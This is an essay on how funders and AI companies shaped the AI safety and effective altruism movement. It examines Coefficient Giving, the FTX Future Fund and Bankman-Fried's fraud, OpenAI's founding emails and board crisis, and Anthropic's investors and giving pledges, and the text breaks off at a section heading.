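*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, examines how people in AI safety come to share ideas about what is worth knowing. It concentrates on web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research papers, and prize competitions.

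The paper begins with an imagined computer-science student who joins a campus group to discuss the ethics of technology. The group reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and debates the future of AI on online forums. The student takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. At each stage, the people and texts the student encounters make the next step seem natural, without anyone deceiving the student or giving orders.

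Ahmed and colleagues conclude that several overlapping groups have become one "epistemic community", with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. Forecasts and prizes help explain how this happened. Suppose a donor offers a prize for the best estimate of when AI will surpass people at most work. Entrants can answer 2030 or 2060, but someone who thinks the question makes no sense has little chance of winning. The thoughtful estimates that the prize attracts then make the question look more important.

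*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography, meaning its authors observed a community to learn how it works. This method is good at showing how ideas spread, but it can't show what people would have believed without the forums and prizes. The authors also chose not to examine other communities in depth, such as researchers who study AI's present harms, so the study can't show whether AI safety is unusually closed.

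The paper's origins also call for some caution. In an interview with Justin Hendrix, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Ahmed said that the project began in 2022, when Bankman-Fried's money looked likely to strengthen an already close-knit group. The paper appeared in *First Monday*'s special issue on AI and power, whose editors gathered papers that had struggled to find a publisher and had the contributors review one another's work. The editors defend this approach as a way to publish criticism that computer scientists don't like to hear. But review by fellow contributors is a weaker check than review by strangers, and it resembles the reliance on trusted colleagues that worries critics of AI safety.

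Ahmed also told Hendrix about some computer-science professors who used grants from Bankman-Fried's fund to get out of teaching for a term and do research on AI safety. According to Ahmed, they treated the money as an ordinary grant and did not look into the ideas behind it. If so, the fund changed what they worked on without first changing what they believed.

Critics inside the field make a similar point about mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of an AI model do. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for it misguided and blamed the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, joked in a 2024 paper that students need advisers, funders need people to give grants to, and "There is free pizza." But students were also asking to work on the subject,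 and many found it fascinating. To separate the effect of their interest from that of the funders' interest, one would have to compare when funding and the number of papers began to grow.

Funders do set research questions, often openly, by publishing calls for proposals. This is an ordinary part of their job, but it becomes a problem when nobody else will pay for work on a different question. *Epistemic Norms* suggests requiring researchers to share their materials publicly and disclose the results of attempts to find faults in their work, so that outsiders can challenge a close-knit group. This would help people catch bad answers, but researchers would still need funding to study neglected questions.

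### Has a funder told anyone what to conclude?

None of these accounts describes a funder ordering a grantee to reach or change a conclusion. Cremer and Kemp blame other scholars. *Doing EA Better* describes an atmosphere. Habryka complains about money that Coefficient refused him or discouraged him from raising.

Like the missing letter in the earlier example, the lack of a reported order lowers the probability of deliberate capture only a little. Habryka's silence is stronger evidence than most people's. He had years of private conversations with Coefficient's staff, no longer relied on it for most of his organisation's work, and was trying to show that it did harm, so he would have had good reason to mention an order if he knew of one.

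Some grantees have also criticised people whom a cautious donor might want to protect. Muehlhauser posted examples of Coefficient's staff and grantees attacking the leading AI companies, though he withdrew two names because Coefficient had never funded them. Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient, as it disclosed in its article about the field's insularity. In that article, Transformer named Coefficient as part of the tight circle of funders and warned that the circle may mistake groupthink for truth.

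Good Ventures' withdrawal therefore remains the clearest exercise of power, but it doesn't meet the standard for deliberate capture, which requires intent. Moskovitz meant to stop funding certain work, but there is no sign that he meant to steer the movement toward some purpose of his own. He even offered to give up his seat on Coefficient's board, though that would have changed little because, as he said himself, his power came from the lack of other donors.

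## Did Sam Bankman-Fried buy or deceive the movement?

For most of 2022, Moskovitz had a rival funder. Sam Bankman-Fried, then worth more than $20 billion on paper, began giving large sums to the same causes at the end of February and went bankrupt in November.

Critics say Sam Bankman-Fried used effective altruism to recruit staff and to look trustworthy, which is mostly true. They also say the movement's leaders knew what he was like and let him buy them. Whether that is true depends on what particular people had heard about him and how they interpreted it.

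### A trading firm for altruists

MacAskill met Bankman-Fried, then a student at MIT, in 2012 or 2013 and persuaded him to take up earning to give. Bankman-Fried went to Jane Street, a trading firm. Michael Lewis's book *Going Infinite* reports that three years later he had given most of his earnings there to three charities, including 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF*, a 2024 EA Forum post, quotes Lewis's account and calculates that Bankman-Fried supplied over a tenth of the money 80,000 Hours raised in its first six years. He also sat on the Centre for Effective Altruism's board, reportedly from 2016 to 2019, and worked there for about two months as director of development.

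In autumn 2017 he started Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, with Tara Mac Aulay, who had helped run the centre. According to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023), they planned to donate half the profits. Luke Ding, a former currency trader and EA donor, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent cryptocurrency worth $110 million. Nearly all the first employees were effective altruists. Naia Bouscal, an engineer there, recalled that the pitch to recruits was "this is an EA thing".

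Bankman-Fried got his first staff and much of his first capital from the movement, on better terms than strangers would have offered. He didn't need to trick anyone into helping, because the stated plan was to give the profits away. He had also donated for years before he had a company whose image needed protecting, which doesn't fit the theory that his altruism was a pose from the start.

Bankman-Fried's statements since FTX collapsed cannot settle what he believed, because he has had to persuade prosecutors, a jury and now a president. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) reports that he applied for a pardon the same week an appeals court upheld his conviction.

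Some effective altruists would find it more worrying if he was sincere. One forum member argued that a mostly-EA group had committed the fraud partly because of EA-style reasoning about consequences. Carmichael (2023), in *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried*, similarly lists among the main criticisms of EA that it encourages people to pursue good ends by harmful means. On this view, the movement helped to corrupt its donor, which is nearly the opposite of being captured by him. After the collapse, MacAskill wrote in *A personal statement on FTX* that wanting to improve the world "in no way justifies fraud". He admitted he had probably been wrong to think such misuse of EA ideas unlikely.

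### The split at Alameda

In April 2018 four Alameda executives asked Bankman-Fried to resign. They had prepared a document, which TIME saw, accusing him of "gross negligence", misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor performance. "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain," they wrote. They offered to buy him out and threatened to leave if he refused. He refused, and they left along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

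Bankman-Fried rebuilt the firm in Hong Kong and started the exchange FTX in spring 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years*, he told customers that FTX kept their deposits safe and separate from the company's own money. In fact, he sent billions of dollars of deposits to Alameda and spent them on investments, political donations and property. Prosecutors also said customers' money had paid for charitable contributions.

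His admirers in the movement meanwhile helped him look honest. MacAskill praised him for being a vegan who drove a Corolla, and repeated his plan to give away 99 percent of his wealth. FTX ran an advertisement in which Bankman-Fried said he was in crypto to make "the biggest global impact for good". When Elon Musk was buying Twitter in 2022, MacAskill texted him an offer to introduce Bankman-Fried as a possible partner. Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill answered, "Very much so!"

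Bankman-Fried manipulated the movement by hiding where his money came from. Many people who took it or praised him would have behaved differently if they had known.

### The Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened to the public in late February 2022. In *Announcing the Future Fund*, it named Bankman-Fried as its main funder and introduced a team of four: Nick Beckstead as chief executive, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and MacAskill. The fund planned to spend at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion.

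The fund made grants in three ways. Its staff chose some projects themselves. It also held an open call, which drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks, and gave more than 100 "regrantors" budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each. The staff checked the grants that regrantors proposed for conflicts of interest and possible harm, and usually approved them within 72 hours. The fund kept the list of regrantors private and paid them based on the amount and quality of their grants.

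The fund's first public update, *We appreciate you!* (2022), covers its grants and investments up to about the middle of June:

| Who chose the project | Grants | Total | To AI | To effective altruism itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fund's staff | 25 | $73m | $5m | $24m |
| Regrantors | 168 | $31m | $11m | $7m |
| Open call | 69 | $27m | $5m | $3m |
| All | 262 | $132m | $20m | $34m |

Regrantors made nearly two-thirds of the grants, but the 25 grants chosen by staff accounted for more than half the money. Effective altruism was the largest category, with 26 percent of the money. Protection against pandemics and other catastrophes received $30 million, and AI received 15 percent of the total. If Bankman-Fried was buying anything with these grants, it was the movement's goodwill more than a turn towards AI.

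By September the fund had committed $210 million, according to ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022). TIME traced about $33 million to organisations connected to MacAskill: $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy and $1.2 million to the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre. MacAskill advised the fund while sitting on the board of Effective Ventures, the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism. This was a plain conflict of interest, even though the money went to institutions and not to him.

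In November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and the exchange turned out to be about $8 billion short. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and their colleagues resigned from the fund and told grantees, in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, that they were sorry they could no longer support them. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried a year later on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. In March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion.

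### What the leaders had heard

TIME interviewed seven people, read emails and other documents from the period, and reported that Mac Aulay and others had warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019. Its sources said Mac Aulay told the three men that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, had taken sole ownership of Alameda after promising to share it, and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates. In one email, a senior figure in EA complained that MacAskill had dismissed such concerns as "rumor". Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* reported that the centre's trustees had also considered the allegations.

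Nobody claims to have warned these leaders of a specific crime. FTX did not exist when the Alameda executives quit, and prosecutors say the fraud began in 2019.

MacAskill (2024) gives a milder account in *Personal reflections on FTX*. He says the people who left Alameda described Bankman-Fried as reckless, bad at managing conflict and too willing to double down, and expected the firm to fail. Several of them checked a draft of his account and called it accurate. But these complaints all concern competence. A reader asked him whether he had also heard complaints about ethics, since TIME's sources insist he did. According to the 2024 forum post, his statements were misleading if he had heard such complaints.

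The two versions also conflict over a phone call in late 2018. Bouscal, who was waiting with Mac Aulay in an airport, told TIME that MacAskill "basically threatened Tara". MacAskill says he doesn't remember threatening anyone, and that the person he spoke to agrees he wasn't trying to intimidate them. Bouscal is a close friend of Mac Aulay's and was giving her impression of a call between two other people, so her account is weak evidence of a threat, though it is better evidence that MacAskill took Bankman-Fried's side.

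MacAskill's main defence is that events seemed to prove the critics wrong. They had predicted failure, but Alameda and FTX then made a fortune and attracted well-known investors. In 2022 some of the same critics took grants from the Future Fund, advised it or traded on FTX. One later wrote of having "conceded epistemic defeat".

A forum member called this evidence "completely meaningless", because people had a financial reason to stay friendly with FTX. That is a good objection about grants and jobs, but it doesn't explain why some former critics kept a large part of their own savings on the exchange. People who suspected that Bankman-Fried was stealing deposits would have taken theirs out.

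Others had doubts that the leaders may never have heard. In November 2021, one forum member estimated a 10 percent chance per year that FTX would lose customers' funds, then lowered the estimate to 5 percent the following March. That person was thinking of hackers and bad investments, not fraud, and lost some savings in the bankruptcy.

The New Yorker reported that in July 2022 someone warned a private Slack group of EA leaders that a government official was investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime. The sender added that his reputation might get "much, much worse". A member of the group recalled little response beyond thanks. MacAskill says he doesn't remember seeing the message. By July 2024 no leader had publicly explained who had read the warning or what they had done about it.

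One person who had worked closely with MacAskill told TIME that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he hadn't been so rich. That is probably right, but leaders may have overlooked his faults because they wanted his money, or they may have taken his success as a sign that he had outgrown those faults. The two would look much the same from outside, and a leader could have done both. Either way, they had been told enough about his honesty that they should have checked him more carefully before vouching for him. Such wishful thinking is a serious failing, but it is not the same as knowingly selling the movement.

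### What the investigators found

Soon after FTX collapsed, Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to examine its relationship with FTX. The lawyers read tens of thousands of documents and interviewed dozens of people. Effective Ventures' *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* (2023) reported that they found no evidence that any of its employees, project leaders or trustees had known about the fraud.

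Halperin (2023), a former federal prosecutor who led the investigation, confirmed this in a public statement. He added that three of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, who had all pleaded guilty, testified at trial that only they and Bankman-Fried knew. Their testimony is stronger evidence than the report, because Effective Ventures was paying Mintz, while the three witnesses had a strong incentive to help prosecutors find other culprits.

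Whether anyone knew about the fraud is a narrow question, however, because a trustee could have ignored three warnings that Bankman-Fried was a liar without knowing that he was committing fraud. Effective Ventures has not published the report, saying that publishing it would expose confidential sources and give up legal privileges. Rebecca Kagan resigned from its board over how it and other EA leaders had handled FTX. She said some leaders had ignored warning signs, promoted Bankman-Fried as a good person and then shown no interest in reform. She wanted an outside investigation with public findings.

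The British charity regulator also held an inquiry. According to Protos' *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted ‘diligently’ after FTX collapse*, it found that the trustees had set aside £3.3 million and $300,000 of FTX money and reported it to the National Crime Agency as possibly criminal. The trustees deserve credit for this, but they did it after the collapse.

Effective Ventures paid the FTX bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. It also announced that it would break itself up, so that the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and its other projects would each have their own board.

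### Was he the "godfather" of Anthropic?

The FTX story came up again in 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Strom (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, argued that much of Anthropic's original funding came from a round that Bankman-Fried led, and that the groups promoting its ideas about regulation belong to the same "clan". Strom left "the investigative research" to other people.

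He is right that the sum was very large. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, reports that Bankman-Fried invested $500 million in late 2021 for about 13.5 percent of Anthropic. The round raised $580 million in total, and Anthropic had previously raised $124 million from other investors, so Bankman-Fried supplied about 71 percent of the money from its first two rounds. Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, two of the colleagues who later pleaded guilty, also invested. Anthropic had about 40 employees at the time and had not released Claude.

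By Anthropic's account, the shares in this round carried no votes, although most investors who supply that much of a young company's money get some say in running it. After FTX failed, Anthropic's founders also had a say in who could buy its stake. They told the bankers not to sell it to Saudi Arabia, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic founders block Saudi Arabia from buying FTX-owned stake*.

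By 2024 new investment had reduced the stake to 7.84 percent. The estate sold it that year in two lots for about $1.34 billion, to buyers including Jane Street, a fund linked to Abu Dhabi and the Ford Foundation. The proceeds helped repay FTX's customers. Estimates of what the shares would be worth now range from just over $30 billion, in Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026), to $117.6 billion, in EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026). The larger figure does not account for the shares Anthropic issued after 2024.

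"Financial godfather" is a fair name for Bankman-Fried if it means an early and generous backer. The case for "spiritual godfather" is weaker. Dario Amodei was already worried about powerful AI when mutual acquaintances introduced the two men, and this shared worry was part of what attracted Bankman-Fried to Anthropic. The investment shows that they moved in the same circles, but not that Bankman-Fried shaped what Anthropic believed. He has had no stake in the company since 2024.

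### What changed when the money vanished

Bankman-Fried's money arrived suddenly and disappeared for reasons unrelated to the merits of AI safety, which makes it the closest thing here to a natural experiment on a donor's power. If he had bought the movement's interest in AI, that interest should have jumped in 2022 and faded afterwards.

The available figures show no such pattern. Effective altruists had been rating AI more highly since 2015 and continued to do so after the collapse. Such risks received about a third of EA funding in 2022 and, on a slightly different definition, 30 percent in 2025. 80,000 Hours had taken Bankman-Fried's money since he worked at Jane Street. It put AI at the top of its list before FTX existed and focused on it even more when he was in prison.

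It was a poor experiment in some ways. The fund operated for less than nine months, which is hardly long enough for a grant to change someone's career, let alone a field. OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month FTX went bankrupt, giving many people a new reason to think about AI. The scandal also drove some people away from EA, whatever they thought of its priorities.

The most serious difficulty with the experiment is that Moskovitz remained a donor. He and Bankman-Fried funded many of the same things, partly on the advice of the same people. Beckstead had made grants at Open Philanthropy before he ran the Future Fund, and the fund thanked his former colleagues there for their help. Moskovitz could therefore keep the field going when Bankman-Fried's money disappeared. The experiment suggests that the movement's concern about AI did not depend on Bankman-Fried, but it doesn't show what would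 happen if Moskovitz left.

The collapse affected organisations more than opinions. Dozens of projects lost money they had received or expected. Effective Ventures began to split up and tightened its checks on donors, and MacAskill said he would stay off boards for a while. Some of what the Future Fund had paid for survived. Longview, which received one of the fund's largest grants, was the second-largest funder of AI safety in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund now lets about 40 people approve fast grants, much as the Future Fund's regrantors did, though on a far smaller scale.

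The movement also lost its main alternative to Moskovitz as a funder. A forum member wrote in 2024 that EA might feel more decentralised, but that many of its organisations seemed "even more centralised around OpenPhil".

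## Did the founders of AI companies use the safety movement for their own ends?

Bankman-Fried gave the movement money, whereas critics say the founders of AI companies gained staff, funding and a reputation for caution from it by talking about safety. These founders, the critics say, then raced to build the systems they had warned about. A month after FTX failed, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru (2022) wrote in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* that EA was driving AI research and "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems" in the name of safety.

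OpenAI and Anthropic both hired people from the movement and took its money, and both sell a technology that their founders have called dangerous. These facts are not disputed, but people disagree about whether the founders believed their own warnings and whether the movement ended up working for the companies.

### What OpenAI's founders told each other

Outsiders can read an unusual amount of OpenAI's early correspondence. Musk's lawsuit against the company made many emails public, and OpenAI published others to answer him. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. Both sides were trying to win a case, so the collection isn't a neutral sample.

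In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would belong to the world through a non-profit but pay its researchers like a start-up. A month later he added that "safety should be a first-class requirement" and proposed five people to govern the technology: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and himself. Altman wanted Moskovitz, EA's future main donor, involved almost two years before any of Moskovitz's money arrived.

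Altman was also thinking about publicity. He and Musk had discussed a public letter on regulation, and Altman wanted to hold it back until the project was under way, so that he could say that building AI had made him think about what constraints the world needed. The timing was calculated, although the rules he planned to call for would presumably have applied to his own laboratory too.

OpenAI's founders talked openly about the mission as a recruiting tool. Days before the launch in December 2015, Musk told Altman, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." In his draft of the announcement, Musk warned that the pay was low and hoped the goal would matter more. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was about to make everyone large counter-offers. He proposed raising salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and told Musk that the recruits were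 joking that DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side.

OpenAI's mission saved it money on salaries. By February 2016, each member of the founding team earned $275,000 a year, plus some stock in Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman ran. Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year.

Recruiting people by appealing to a mission isn't evidence of wrongdoing by itself. Hospitals also recruit doctors by telling them they will save lives. It would be manipulation if the founders didn't believe in the mission or told recruits things that weren't true.

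One exchange comes close to showing that they did. In January 2016 someone sent Musk a Slate Star Codex post arguing that giving AI away could make it more dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got nearer to building AI. He wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science", but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered, "Yup." A researcher who joined because OpenAI gave its work away would have wanted to know this. But OpenAI didn't hide the plan for long. In March another founder, Greg Brockman, drafted an answer for *Wired* saying that OpenAI might later hold back dangerous technology, though he didn't mention that openness helped with hiring.

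At least one of the founders, Musk, also exaggerated their funding. He insisted on announcing a commitment of $1 billion, because $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and he promised to cover whatever others didn't. He gave $38 million, according to the Associated Press's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

It is harder to judge whether they meant what they wrote about safety. Musk was frightened of AI and paying for the laboratory, so Altman and Brockman would have sounded worried in their emails to him whether they were or not. A letter that Sutskever wrote to Musk for himself and Brockman in September 2017 is better evidence. The founders were planning a for-profit company to raise more money, and Musk wanted to control it. Sutskever objected that this could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI",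 when OpenAI's purpose was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". Musk replied that he would stop funding them until they made a firm commitment to stay.

People who used safety only as a slogan would probably not have risked losing their main donor over it. But Sutskever and Brockman were also bargaining over their own power and shares, and they admitted in the same letter that they had let the prospect of financial return drive their decisions. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation". These two co-founders were unsure of his motives after working with him for nearly two years, so outsiders have good reason to be cautious about their own guesses.

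In a January 2018 email to Musk, Brockman argued for real safety work, partly because it would help OpenAI win. Critics could cite his line "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground," but he went on to list what OpenAI would have to do to keep that high ground. He said it should try its best to remain a non-profit, and put more effort into safety than the "fig leaf" that Musk had seen at other institutions, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies."

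The commitment to remain a non-profit was weaker. Six months before that email, Brockman was planning to start a for-profit stage in 2018, and two months after it, Altman was designing an investment with returns capped at 50 times the amount invested. Brockman's stake in OpenAI is now worth about $30 billion. That doesn't prove he planned to get rich, but donors and employees who relied on the non-profit have good reason to feel let down.

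### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. The grant bought no shares. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, got a seat on OpenAI's board and was to oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that the case for the grant rested more on this partnership than on what the money would pay for.

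The page ends by disclosing that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, also advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Dario's sister Daniela. These relationships have therefore been public for nearly ten years. The disclosure lets readers allow for a conflict of interest, but they can't tell from it whether someone without friends at OpenAI would have made the same grant.

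The blogger Ben Hoffman thought Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI meant little to OpenAI as money, though by his count it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI-safety grants combined. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), he concluded that OpenAI gained something more valuable than cash, the safety movement's endorsement.

Hoffman was probably right about the endorsement, but he seems to have underestimated how much the money mattered. Musk's contributions totaled only $38 million. The grant provided $10 million a year, and in July 2017 Sutskever estimated that OpenAI could expand from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 for about $17 million to $18 million over the next year, including running costs. Open Philanthropy in turn hoped to gain legitimacy from OpenAI. It expected a leading laboratory to make worrying about AI respectable, and both sides may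 have got what they wanted.

OpenAI's founders don't seem to have schemed to get this endorsement. They had asked Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy answered with the larger proposal. In the EA Forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one participant summed up Altman's attitude at the time as "we'd love to have you. no worries if not."

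Karnofsky doesn't seem to have become a compliant director either. In September 2017 Altman told Shivon Zilis, who advised Musk, that Karnofsky was "irked" by the for-profit plan and might give much more if OpenAI remained a non-profit. Altman mentioned $100 million. Musk heard this third-hand, and Altman had reasons to make non-profit funding sound plentiful. If the account is true, Karnofsky, the movement's representative, was trying to use money to hold OpenAI to its charter.

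He didn't succeed in the long run, since OpenAI later created a for-profit arm. Open Philanthropy had promised to ask whether the partnership led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". In the published emails from Karnofsky's first year on the board, nobody credits him with changing a decision. That is only weak evidence that he had no influence, because directors do much of their work in conversation and, as a participant in the forum discussion pointed out, it is hard to show what any one director changed.

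### A test of who controlled whom

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the directors who voted to remove him had ties to EA. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within days, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats. Sutskever had also voted to remove Altman but later reversed his position (Metz 2024, *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business*).

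Altman's firing and return suggests that neither the movement nor OpenAI controlled the other. The board used its legal power to remove him but couldn't keep him out, as it would have if the movement had controlled the company. If OpenAI had controlled the movement, one would expect Toner and McCauley to have protected Altman, or at least to have kept quiet.

The episode is stronger evidence against the idea that the movement ran OpenAI than against the idea that OpenAI won over the movement, because a company could win over most of a movement and still fail to persuade two directors. The movement was also not solely responsible for Altman's firing. Toner and McCauley, who had ties to it, needed the votes of two directors who did not, and the board's stated complaint was about honesty rather than dangerous technology.

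The employees and Microsoft decided the outcome. In June 2015 Altman had wanted to pay researchers in a way that was "uncorrelated to what they build", to reduce conflicts of interest. By 2023 many employees owned a share of OpenAI's future profits, and firing Altman put that share at risk. They may also have liked him, or thought that the board had behaved badly and explained itself poorly. OpenAI's mission had helped attract these employees, but they did not side with the directors who were supposed to protect it.

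### What the Musk trial settled

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. After three weeks of testimony from Musk, Altman, Brockman, Toner, McCauley and others, a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict on May 18 and dismissed his claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, according to Michigan Public (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

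Goldman (2026) points out in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. The court therefore did not clear Altman of stealing a charity.

The jury found that Musk knew of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). That damaged his story that he had been kept in the dark, and his own emails damage it more. In November 2015, before OpenAI launched, he wrote that it would "probably" be better to have an ordinary company "with a parallel nonprofit". According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*, he agreed to a for-profit structure in 2017, and the talks ended because the others wouldn't give him full control.

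But Musk was an insider. The trial did not settle whether OpenAI misled people who had not read his emails, such as a researcher who took a pay cut in 2016 to work for a non-profit.

The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still exists. Its 26 percent stake in the company is worth about $130 billion on paper, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. Its job includes holding the company to its mission, but most of its directors also sit on the company's board, Inside Philanthropy (2026) reports, so they would largely be overseeing themselves.

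### Anthropic's ties and denials

Anthropic has closer ties to EA than OpenAI ever had. Jaan Tallinn led its first funding round in 2021, Moskovitz was another early investor, and Bankman-Fried's FTX supplied most of the money in the second round. *Time* magazine found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders.

Neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). This can sound evasive, because as a doctoral student Dario discussed an idea that could serve as a definition of effective altruism. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder of Anthropic, was also a doctoral student then, and remembers sharing a car with him and talking about "thoroughly investigating what kinds of charitable causes could do the most good". *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*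 (Pollard, 2026) presents this story as the beginning of their friendship.

Still, people can share a movement's ideas and have friends in it without wanting its name. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the EA Forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. The Amodeis also have a commercial reason to avoid the label, because Bankman-Fried disgraced it and the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September 2026. A chief executive in that position would avoid it whatever he believed, so the denials are very weak evidence of Dario Amodei's views.

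Karnofsky's hiring is a better reason for complaint. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 to help with its safety strategy, and the company did not announce it. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported the news the following month, after Karnofsky had updated his LinkedIn profile, and a spokesperson confirmed it. Most companies don't announce most hires, and Karnofsky wasn't hiding the job if he listed it on LinkedIn. But Anthropic should have announced this one, because Karnofsky is married to its president and helped create the main funder of the outside groups that judge the company's safety. Open Philanthropy had volunteered similar information on its own website in 2017.

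Moskovitz also had a conflict of interest, since he owned part of Anthropic while paying for much of the research and advocacy meant to keep AI companies safe. A spokesperson told *The New York Times* that he and Cari Tuna had moved their Anthropic shares to a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. The couple haven't named the non-profit. The transfer removes the personal motive, but if the non-profit has kept the shares, it will still have more to give away when Anthropic does well.

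### How much money could come back

The movement's main funder gave OpenAI $30 million. Anthropic's founders and employees may soon give the movement far more than that. Most of the gifts they have promised will be in stock, and the company sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026.

| Source | Rough value at $83 a share | What is still uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Who will govern it, and when it will pay out |
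| Employees' pledges | $20 billion | Many employees can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for those pledges | $46 billion | How soon the money will reach working charities |
| The seven co-founders' pledges | $112 billion | Whether they will keep them, and who will benefit |

The figures come to about $250 billion, based on share counts and estimates in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The title comes from the description of the founders' pledges in Anthropic's prospectus. Each founder has promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, but the promise isn't legally binding. Earlier in the year, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* used a lower valuation and put the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion. At the offering price, the founders' pledges are worth 14 times everything Coefficient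 has directed to charity since 2014.

Nobody knows how much of this will go to EA causes. Anthropic's own giving so far has been fairly conventional. It has committed $200 million to studying and dealing with AI's effects on jobs, $150 million to placing young workers at non-profits and $50 million to charities in the Bay Area, starting with a food bank and a toy programme. (It also spends on politics, but that isn't charity.)

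EA charities have higher hopes for the employees. Woo reports in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that many AI researchers have links to the movement, and neglected causes such as wild animal welfare could benefit. If employees gave a tenth of their pledged and matched stock to EA causes, the gift would be worth $6.6 billion, more than three times what the whole movement raised in 2025. The money wouldn't necessarily all go to AI safety, and Peter Singer hopes the new donors will help reduce extreme poverty.

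Anthropic's founders can give away their shares without giving up control. A special share gives the seven of them 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder questions. A founder keeps a say in how to use those votes while holding just 2 percent of their original shares, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can appoint most of the board. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calculates that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI-safety body.

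### Too close to object?

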